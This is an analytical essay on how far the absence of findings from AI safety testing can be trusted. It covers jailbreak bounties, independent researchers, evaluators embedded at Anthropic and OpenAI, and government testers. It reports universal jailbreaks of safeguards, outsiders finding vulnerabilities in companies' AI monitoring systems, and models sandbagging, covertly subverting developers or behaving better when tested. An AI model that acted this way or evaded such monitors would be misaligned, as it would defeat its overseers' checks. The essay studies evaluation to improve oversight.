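The increase doesn't show that the $25,000 had gone unclaimed. OpenAI may have raised the price because nobody had won, as Schechter recommended, or because someone had won and it wanted more reports like that one. Outsiders can't evaluate a null result from an announcement of prizes and rules alone. They also need to know how many people took part, how long they spent and whether anyone claimed the prize.

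### Why real flaws can go unclaimed

Restricting entry can raise or lower the chance of finding a flaw. Anthropic selected hunters for its first bounty partly for their experience, which should have made the average hour of testing more productive. But it turned away about half the applicants, one of whom might have tried an unusual approach. A developer can also withhold future invitations, so a hunter who wants to be in the next programme has a reason not to embarrass the company.

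A strict definition of a win can turn serious findings into a null result. In Anthropic's first bounty, nine reports gave substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. That didn't count as a universal jailbreak, although an attacker could combine several partial ones. The definition can also be too generous, and Sharma and colleagues believe it was here. They say the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. Someone judging the result would need to see the partial successes as well as the overall outcome.

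Hunters will also search less if they doubt that the developer will pay. Ozment notes that a software company could falsely claim that it already knew about a flaw, or understate its severity to pay less. A hunter who expects only a 50% chance of being paid will value a $100,000 prize at $50,000, and in the example would stop searching when the chance of a flaw fell to 20% instead of 10%. Ozment proposes having a trusted third party verify reports, rank their severity and hold the prize money in advance. Anthropic runs its programmes through the bounty company HackerOne, but in the public challenge it decided for itself which jailbreaks were universal. It did pay two finishers who weren't entitled to a prize under its rules, which probably made its next offer more believable.

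Confidentiality terms reduce the reporting probability, r. Some software companies require hunters to stay silent as a condition of taking part. A company could then pay for a flaw, leave it unfixed and let outsiders assume that nobody had found one. A third party could prevent this by publishing the number of successful claims, even if the details stay secret for safety reasons.

Some hunters may get better offers from criminals. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017) discusses research on conventional software in which criminals paid at least as much as legitimate buyers for tools that exploit vulnerabilities. A hunter can also sell the same flaw twice, first to the developer and then to criminals who will use it before it is repaired. Ozment suggests holding back part of the reward if attacks appear before the repair, but this deters resale only if the amount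 held back exceeds what a criminal would pay. Most academics and professional testers would presumably refuse to sell to criminals at any price, so an unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that they could not find a flaw than that criminals have none.

Others may keep a flaw to themselves until the prize goes up. If a hunter had a winning jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June 2026 and guessed that OpenAI was about to double the reward, they would have gained by waiting unless the chance of someone else claiming it first was above 50%. A group of hunters could also agree to hold out together. Ozment recommends keeping the number of testers secret to make such agreements harder. Outsiders need that number to judge a null result, but the organiser could publish it after the bounty closes.

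Raw counts of attempts can also exaggerate the effort. Anthropic gave hunters free access to its models, and some may have used them for ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted only queries from users whose queries the filters blocked more than 5% of the time. A developer that didn't make this correction could report a much higher count.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Third-party testers attack released models without a prize or an invitation. They still need an account, so they usually work under the developer's terms of service.

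*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had suspended the accounts of researchers working in good faith, without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account.

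These risks affect both searching and reporting. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers wait for others to go first, or study milder problems because a company is less likely to object. That lowers the chance of finding the most serious flaws. Others share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may safely publish. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows these pressures exist but not how common they are.

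Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbor, in which a developer promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Because a malicious user could pretend to be a researcher, they suggest letting universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account. Alternatively, companies could keep their usual enforcement but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Either option would reduce the developer's control over who does the testing. Longpre and colleagues say developers can otherwise favour people with connections at the company.

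In July 2023, many of the leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting protection for outside researchers. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. Some paid for security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to research on safety more broadly.

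People who join a bounty may have more legal protection than people who test the same model uninvited. The US Department of Justice has said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but showing that a chatbot is biased or gives harmful answers may not count as "security research" in that sense. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should protect this work explicitly. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that its programmes had reduced the legal risk for their participants.

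A safe harbor would probably lead independent researchers to search and publish more, but it would not by itself make their silence useful evidence that a model is hard to break. An academic who spends 50 hours attacking a model and fails will rarely write a paper about it. Outsiders see the successes but not the number of attempts, so they can't tell whether a model without published jailbreaks is hard to break or few researchers have tried.

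### Where to send a flaw

An uninvited researcher who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software testers have standard rules about whom to notify and when, but that people who find flaws in AI models do not. A flaw in a model can also affect every company that uses the model in its products.

*FLARE-AI*, a 2026 study of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues, found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels open to them, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Someone whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models generally had to report it to each company separately.

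The study also introduces a shared form, designed with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter fills it in once and can send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and public databases. Using more than one recipient could raise r considerably. If each of three recipients had an independent 40% chance of making a flaw public, the chance that at least one did so would be 78%. In practice their decisions would be linked, since a coordinating body may wait for the developer to finish a repair. Sending the report to others is also optional, so a researcher who fears losing access can still tell only the developer, or nobody.

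## Bringing in outside evaluators on the developer's terms

Outsiders who want to study an unreleased model, its training records or the monitors used on it inside the company need an invitation from the developer, which sets the terms. The terms determine who does the testing, who pays, how long it lasts, what the testers may see, who chooses the questions and who is invited back. Some terms affect how hard evaluators try, while others limit what they could find however hard they tried.

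### Testing nearly finished models

Until recently, developers who invited outside evaluators mostly had them test a nearly finished model shortly before its launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR did the other three, all of Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

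The tests could be rushed. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models such as o1, and thought it would probably have gotten better performance from them with more effort. Some testers reportedly had only days with o3. However, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates.

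Two testers who spend five eight-hour days looking for a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average have only about an 8% chance of finding it.

More time would not always help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which specialises in AI models that covertly work against their developers, points out that a dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't observe by sending prompts to a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

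Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it gains if developers accept this argument. But the argument seems right about incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A tester who receives only the launch version would find such problems at an hourly rate (λ in the stopping rule) close to zero, so a null result would be almost worthless even after a year of testing.

Some developers had already tried giving evaluators more access. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, it saw unredacted internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. That exercise was not tied to any release, so METR did not have to finish before a launch date.

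Shorter visits also produced results. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several new ones. With the right access, one or two outsiders can evidently find flaws in a few weeks that the developer's staff have missed.

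### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By mid-November, the two companies had announced the following arrangements, among others.

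| Developer and evaluator | Resources | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff with company equipment, workspace and employee-like access | Risk assessments that METR publishes |
| Anthropic and Accenture | At least $1 billion from each company over five years | Red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
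| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, without a fee | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, logs and monitoring records from one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire researchers inside OpenAI, using their company's software | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI improve them |

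Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR.

### Who chooses the evaluators

The developer chose every evaluator in the table. In Gujarat, auditors were assigned at random, so they could not win customers by being lenient. Nothing comparable stops an AI developer from choosing lenient evaluators, though neither company seems to have picked only lenient ones. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's terms but calls its partners credible.

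Developers tend to choose people they already know. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Like other social ties, that history may help evaluators find problems but also lead them to report those problems more mildly.

After choosing an outside organisation, a developer can also influence which people that organisation sends. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each person sent by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to screen outsiders before giving them access to its most valuable secrets, but it could also cite confidentiality to reject someone with a history of embarrassing AI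 companies. Publishing how many people the developer rejected, and on which of the three grounds, would help outsiders judge whether this had happened.

### Fees and free computing

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers their computing costs, lends them devices and gives them a workspace. An evaluator can spend a fee on anything, whereas computing that it can use only for the test just makes the search cheaper.

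Suppose an hour's search costs an evaluator $100, of which $60 is computing. If finding a flaw is worth $100,000 to the evaluator and λ is 0.01, it stops once it thinks the chance that a flaw exists has fallen to 10%. If the developer pays for the computing, the evaluator's hourly cost drops to $40 and it continues until that chance falls to 4%. Free computing therefore makes a null result stronger evidence that there is no flaw, as long as the developer can't cut off the computing when the evaluator gets close to finding one.

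METR takes no compensation for its assessments and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded mainly by other donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

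METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and it uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth money and are the main thing the companies sell. METR could turn them into cash only by reselling them, which even Gyges doesn't expect. But if a company stopped supplying tokens, METR would have to spend donations to replace them or do less research. This makes METR financially dependent on the companies, though probably less than it was, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR can use donations to buy tokens for public models, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the company's offices.

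Accenture's position is much weaker. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses deploy AI. A serious flaw in Claude could therefore be awkward for Accenture as a contractor, user and adviser. Accenture has a large reputation to protect, as Standard & Poor's did in 1974.

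Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money. Until such funding exists, Anthropic can either pay evaluators itself or rely on the few who can raise donations.

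Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a good sign of independence, but a firm that a developer might one day buy still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

### How long they have

Six people working 40 hours a week for four months put in roughly 4,000 hours. If Apollo spent all of them on one flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average, it would have a 98% chance of finding it. One person looking for the same flaw for three weeks would have an 11% chance. But Apollo has four questions to answer. If it divided its time evenly among them, its chance of finding any given flaw like this would be about 64%.

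A fixed end date is easier to judge than "ongoing" access, because readers can at least estimate the hours. But it can force evaluators to choose between following up something strange and finishing the report. Transluce's six-week period starts in early December 2026, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. A second assessment lets evaluators return to questions they left open, but they will also have it in mind while writing their first report.

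METR's six-person team at Anthropic faces no comparable deadline, so it can abandon a poor line of inquiry without losing much. That doesn't guarantee the team will spend its time on Anthropic's most worrying systems.

### What they can see

METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff. If they notice something in one place, they can follow it to another without first explaining to a manager why it matters.

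OpenAI gives each evaluator the access that OpenAI considers necessary for the task. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, read their raw reasoning, and examine selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

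OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these agreements as a first phase. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes them as fulfilling not Altman's promise of access but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true, and credits OpenAI for doing something nobody had forced it to do. He hopes the agreements lead to the access Altman promised, but reads OpenAI's silence about that promise as a sign that it is backing away.

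Narrow access has a security justification, since six outsiders who can open almost anything could also leak it. But a narrow scope also lets the developer determine, perhaps unintentionally, which flaws outsiders can find. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can take any refusals into account.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter in addition to access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

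### Who sets the questions

Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims, but warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

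When evaluators work from a developer's claims, a null result is easier to interpret because readers know what the evaluators tried to disprove. But the developer may never have made a claim about the most dangerous thing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify cleanly, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence in whatever way seems promising.

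METR's agreement with OpenAI combines the two approaches. OpenAI picked the training run, its largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward), and METR sets its own priorities within it. How much this restriction weakens a finding of nothing depends on where the flaws are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI's systems contain a serious problem, and a 60% chance that such a problem would show up in the chosen run. If METR would catch 90% of the problems there and report every one it caught, it would have a 54% chance of detecting a serious problem if one existed. If METR then found nothing, the chance of a serious problem somewhere in OpenAI's systems would be 16%, compared with 4% if METR could search all of them equally well.

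Goodfire is mainly answering OpenAI's questions, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI developers' industry body, recognises this as a legitimate use of outsiders, who can supply skills or capacity that a company's own testers lack. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not designed to inform the public about their safety.

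### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges wrote the most forceful criticism of these arrangements in September, a month before METR's team moved in. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. Accountants normally have to step aside if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the same rules.

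Gyges also traces connections through METR's donors. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient once funded the organisation METR split off from, and more recently funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's rule against donations from AI companies' employees does not, as worded, cover investors.

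The funding seems less worrying than the friendships. A foundation that pays for research into catastrophic AI risk presumably wants METR to find any such risk, even if some of its backers own shares in Anthropic. But a friendship can affect an evaluator's judgement without anyone wanting it to. The forensic experts had spent only about 15 minutes with the lawyer, and METR's staff have known some of the people they assess for much longer.

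Ties to AI companies are also hard to avoid in a small field. Most people who know how to investigate frontier models have worked with, studied with or applied for jobs alongside people at the companies that build them. An evaluator could keep those with the closest ties off an assessment. It could also bar its staff from joining a company for some time after assessing it, which would at least reduce the temptation to impress a future employer. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

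Cotra's more general answer to the problem of friendly evaluators is to publish the evidence. If a report explains what the evaluators saw and how they interpreted it, other scientists can tell whether they were too generous. METR could only partly do this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement where friendship could most easily affect it.

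Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would cover about 150,000 in a working year, or 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for security incidents. METR will have to rely on automated searches, possibly using models made by the company it is assessing.

But a small team can have a larger effect than the amount it reads would suggest. Gathering material for METR led Anthropic's staff to the fourth security incident, which their own scan had missed. In three weeks, one METR employee found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

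### Who gets invited back

Gyges's remaining objection is that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

The stopping rule shows roughly how much an evaluator's wish to be invited back could reduce its effort. Suppose an evaluator values its next engagement with a developer at $2 million, and publishing a damaging finding would lower its chance of getting that engagement by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of $200,000. If the finding would otherwise be worth $300,000 to the evaluator in reputation and donations, its net gain is $100,000. With a 30% prior, a cost of $100 an hour and a λ of 0.01, an evaluator that publishes whatever it finds would then stop after about 135 hours instead of 252, and a null result would leave a 10% chance of a flaw instead of 3%. If publication lowered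 its chance of returning by 15 points, the expected loss would be $300,000 and the evaluator would gain nothing by searching.

Evaluators who fear a catastrophe will place more value on finding a problem, but they may also tell themselves that keeping their access will do more good in the long run than publishing one harsh report. Cotra's colleagues at METR could reason this way without being greedy, and the argument is harder to resist because it might be correct.

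METR's record suggests that it does not avoid criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

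These cases count against Gyges's prediction, but they are fairly mild tests of it, because Anthropic could accept both criticisms without withdrawing a model. A report that led Anthropic to cancel a major launch would strain the relationship far more, and nobody yet knows how either side would behave.

Anthropic has publicly promised to host evaluators, so expelling METR after such a report would be embarrassing. But the company could answer METR's questions more slowly or leave it off the next project. All 12 of the model evaluations METR lists as partnerships involved OpenAI or Anthropic, so losing either would cut off much of what it studies. Only a rule that stops developers from hiring and dismissing their own evaluators could remove the problem entirely.

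### The AEF-1 standard

Outsiders can judge these pressures only if they know the terms of the evaluator's work. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators can cite a shared standard when asking every developer for the same conditions, and readers can more easily compare engagements.

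Transluce's announcement already discloses the length of the pilot, the absence of a fee, OpenAI's control over staff and access, and the process for disputes. Disputes go through OpenAI's executives to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can go directly to the committee if that fails.

Readers should check whether an evaluator says that its engagement met AEF-1 or only that it used the standard to describe the conditions, since those conditions may have been poor. Even when an engagement meets every minimum, the evaluator may still search lazily, because operating conditions can make good work possible but can't ensure it.

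### How far each null result would go

METR's work at Anthropic could produce the most informative null result of the group. If METR reported that it had looked for a particular kind of misconduct across training and internal use and found none, its broad access would make it plausible that the search had a high chance of detecting such misconduct. The result would be much weaker evidence about anything METR had not had time to examine. Social ties would matter least for a clear-cut question, such as whether a model had broken into a server, and most for a judgement about whether the overall risk was acceptable.

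If Apollo found nothing, that would be good evidence against covert subversion in the models, training records and internal use that OpenAI showed it. Apollo isn't testing whether the same models can help someone make a weapon, so its result wouldn't be evidence that they can't. A finding of nothing by METR at OpenAI would apply to the chosen training run and might not hold for the next one.

Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests, not trying to break its models. If it found no serious weakness in the tests, outsiders could reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's own null results, but they would learn little directly about whether the models are safe. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a clean public report would not cover those models.

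If Goodfire published nothing, that would mean very little, because its main readers are inside OpenAI. Accenture's null results will be hard to trust on their own while Anthropic pays for them, however competent Accenture's staff are. They would be more convincing if Accenture published its methods and a tester with no financial stake repeated a sample of the work. How far readers could trust a null result from SecureBio would depend on which biological dangers it tested for and how much of its report Anthropic let it publish. Readers can't learn either from seeing SecureBio on a list of evaluators.

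## Relying on government testers

Government testers are funded by taxpayers, so they don't risk losing a client when they report a damaging finding, whereas Accenture could lose its contract with Anthropic. Government testers can also draw on knowledge that private firms can't buy. A government chemist who knows how states have made nerve agents can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make one, and colleagues in the intelligence services may know what attackers are trying to do.

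But government testers answer to ministers. A minister may want AI companies to invest in the country, or want to show that the country is ahead of a rival, and may not welcome a finding that makes either harder. Most government testers also need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, so they could lose access, as METR could.

### Who can demand a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compel a developer to hand over a model. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", and its *Updates on AISI's work* also lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The access can still be deep. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, its researchers could read the model's full reasoning.

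The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under its earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department has since told CAISI to keep working through voluntary agreements. CAISI describes itself as the industry's main US government contact for testing.

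A company may still find CAISI harder to refuse than METR. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, such as those that followed the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. Developers therefore have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the department. That probably makes CAISI's access more secure, but also makes it dependent on politics.

The EU's AI Act gives the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate a risk on a European scale. The Office can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only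 in August 2026, so the Office has little record to judge. They cover models that companies offer in the EU, and may not reach a model that a developer uses only internally.

| Tester | Access to closed models | Can it compel access? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Agreements with developers | No | Many results by model name, but safeguard results mostly without names |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | No | Detailed comparisons of Chinese models with American ones |
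| European AI Office | Legal demand | Yes, for models on the EU market | No general duty to publish evaluations, and a duty to protect trade secrets |

The power to compel access raises the chance of finding a flaw (d) but does little to raise the chance that outsiders hear about it (r). If the European AI Office found a serious flaw and persuaded the developer to fix it, the public might never learn about the flaw or the fix.

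### What the new names signalled

Both national institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. The British government renamed its institute in February and said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the department that oversees the testers was seeking to work with one of the companies they test.

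The American change came in June and went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation. CAISI's tasks include opposing what the department considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and CAISI describes itself as a key part of NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". An agency that both tests and promotes American models has a reason to prefer favorable findings about them.

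Renaming Britain's AISI seems to have changed its emphasis more than its research. It still studies whether models could escape human control, sabotage safety research or manipulate people. But its silence about political bias in a model is no evidence that the model is unbiased, because the government has said the institute does not focus on that subject.

### The UK institute's record against safeguards

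UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Posing as attackers, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems have become much harder to break. An expert broke one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. AISI found much less progress in other areas, at some other companies, and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray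 Swan, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

A failure by testers with this record would be informative. AISI hasn't said how many systems "every" covers, but suppose it was ten. An outsider who began with no opinion about AISI's skill would then put its chance of breaking the next breakable system at 11 in 12, or 92%. Since the same record suggests that nearly all systems are breakable, the outsider might put the chance that the next one has a universal jailbreak at 95% before the test. If AISI then reported that it had failed, that chance would fall to 61%, so the outsider should still think that someone could probably break the system. A failure by a tester with a detection probability of 0.3 would lower the chance only to 93%.

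That calculation assumes that AISI's skill keeps up with the defences. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find on average, an expert who searches for 40 hours will almost certainly find it. If the average rose another fortyfold, to 280 hours, the same search would have only a 13% chance of success. Readers would therefore need to know how long AISI searched before treating its past successes as a reason to trust a finding of nothing. But AISI's methods are also improving. In February 2026, it published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

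The trends report also doesn't name the two systems it compares. AISI says it wants to show broad trends, not compare developers. This may help it keep its access, but a buyer can't tell whether their supplier's model was the one that lasted 10 minutes. Ministers also chose what to emphasise. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledges that every system remained vulnerable and adds that "huge strides are being made".

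AISI does name models elsewhere, though unevenly. By late October 2026, seven posts on its blog named an Anthropic or OpenAI model in the title or summary, and none named a Google model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and is one of AISI's partners. AISI may have had less access to Google's models, agreed to different terms or found less worth reporting. Outsiders can't tell which, so the lack of bad news about Google's models shouldn't reassure anyone.

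AISI has never caught a model "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly to hide what it can do) during its tests unless someone had told the model to. To see whether it would notice, AISI tried its detection methods on models it had instructed to sandbag. Some methods worked well on small models, but accuracy fell with a larger model on a more complex task. The null result is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which people worry about most.

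### Testing Chinese models

CAISI's best-known public work is on Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate these models, publish the results, and look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence.

In 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. That November, CAISI judged that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by spring 2026.

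A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On one set of 41 tasks, the American models produced 20 full exploits and Kimi K3 produced none (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*).

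Lutnick promptly cited the assessment as proof that the United States leads in AI. American officials like to hear that Chinese models are weak and unsafe. A tester who wanted to please them would search hard for bad safeguards but wouldn't try as hard to get the best performance out of the model. National bias should therefore make CAISI more likely to find safeguard flaws in Chinese models and to miss dangerous skills.

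Outsiders can check CAISI's findings about safeguards, because many of the models it tests are open-weight and anyone with the hardware can repeat the attack. A claim that a model can't do something calls for more caution. A null result such as "no full exploits in 41 tasks" would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, even if the tasks were a random sample and the testers got the model to perform at its best.

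There is some reason to doubt that the testers got the most out of Kimi K3. It uses an unusually large amount of text to reason, and critics suspect that it hit the test's limit while its results were still improving. AISI has found in other work that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, and has acknowledged that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. On the other hand, the testers don't seem to have been looking for an excuse to call the model harmless. They ran one simulated attack on a company network ten times, and Kimi K3 completed it once. If its true success rate is one in ten, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes.

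UK AISI's separate tests provide a partial check on CAISI's figures. AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were level on hacking tasks with closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 covers several subjects, so the results are not directly comparable, but both institutes found a gap of roughly similar size. AISI is an imperfect check because the UK and US governments are allies and their institutes work together.

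To judge whether CAISI tests American models as rigorously as Chinese ones, outsiders would need to see results from the same attacks on both, with the American models named and their failures described in as much detail. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models use American models mainly as a baseline. Any difference in treatment need not come from patriotism alone. CAISI can download an open Chinese model and criticize it freely without losing access to the next one, but a harsh report on a closed American model could strain the voluntary agreement that gives CAISI access.

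Congress is adding to the pressure on CAISI to find problems with Chinese models. In November 2026, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models may have dangerous properties that ordinary evaluations don't detect. American models may have them too. But a CAISI official who finds nothing wrong with a Chinese model now has to explain this to politicians who expect a problem, which probably isn't the case for an American model.

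### When the tester has the accident

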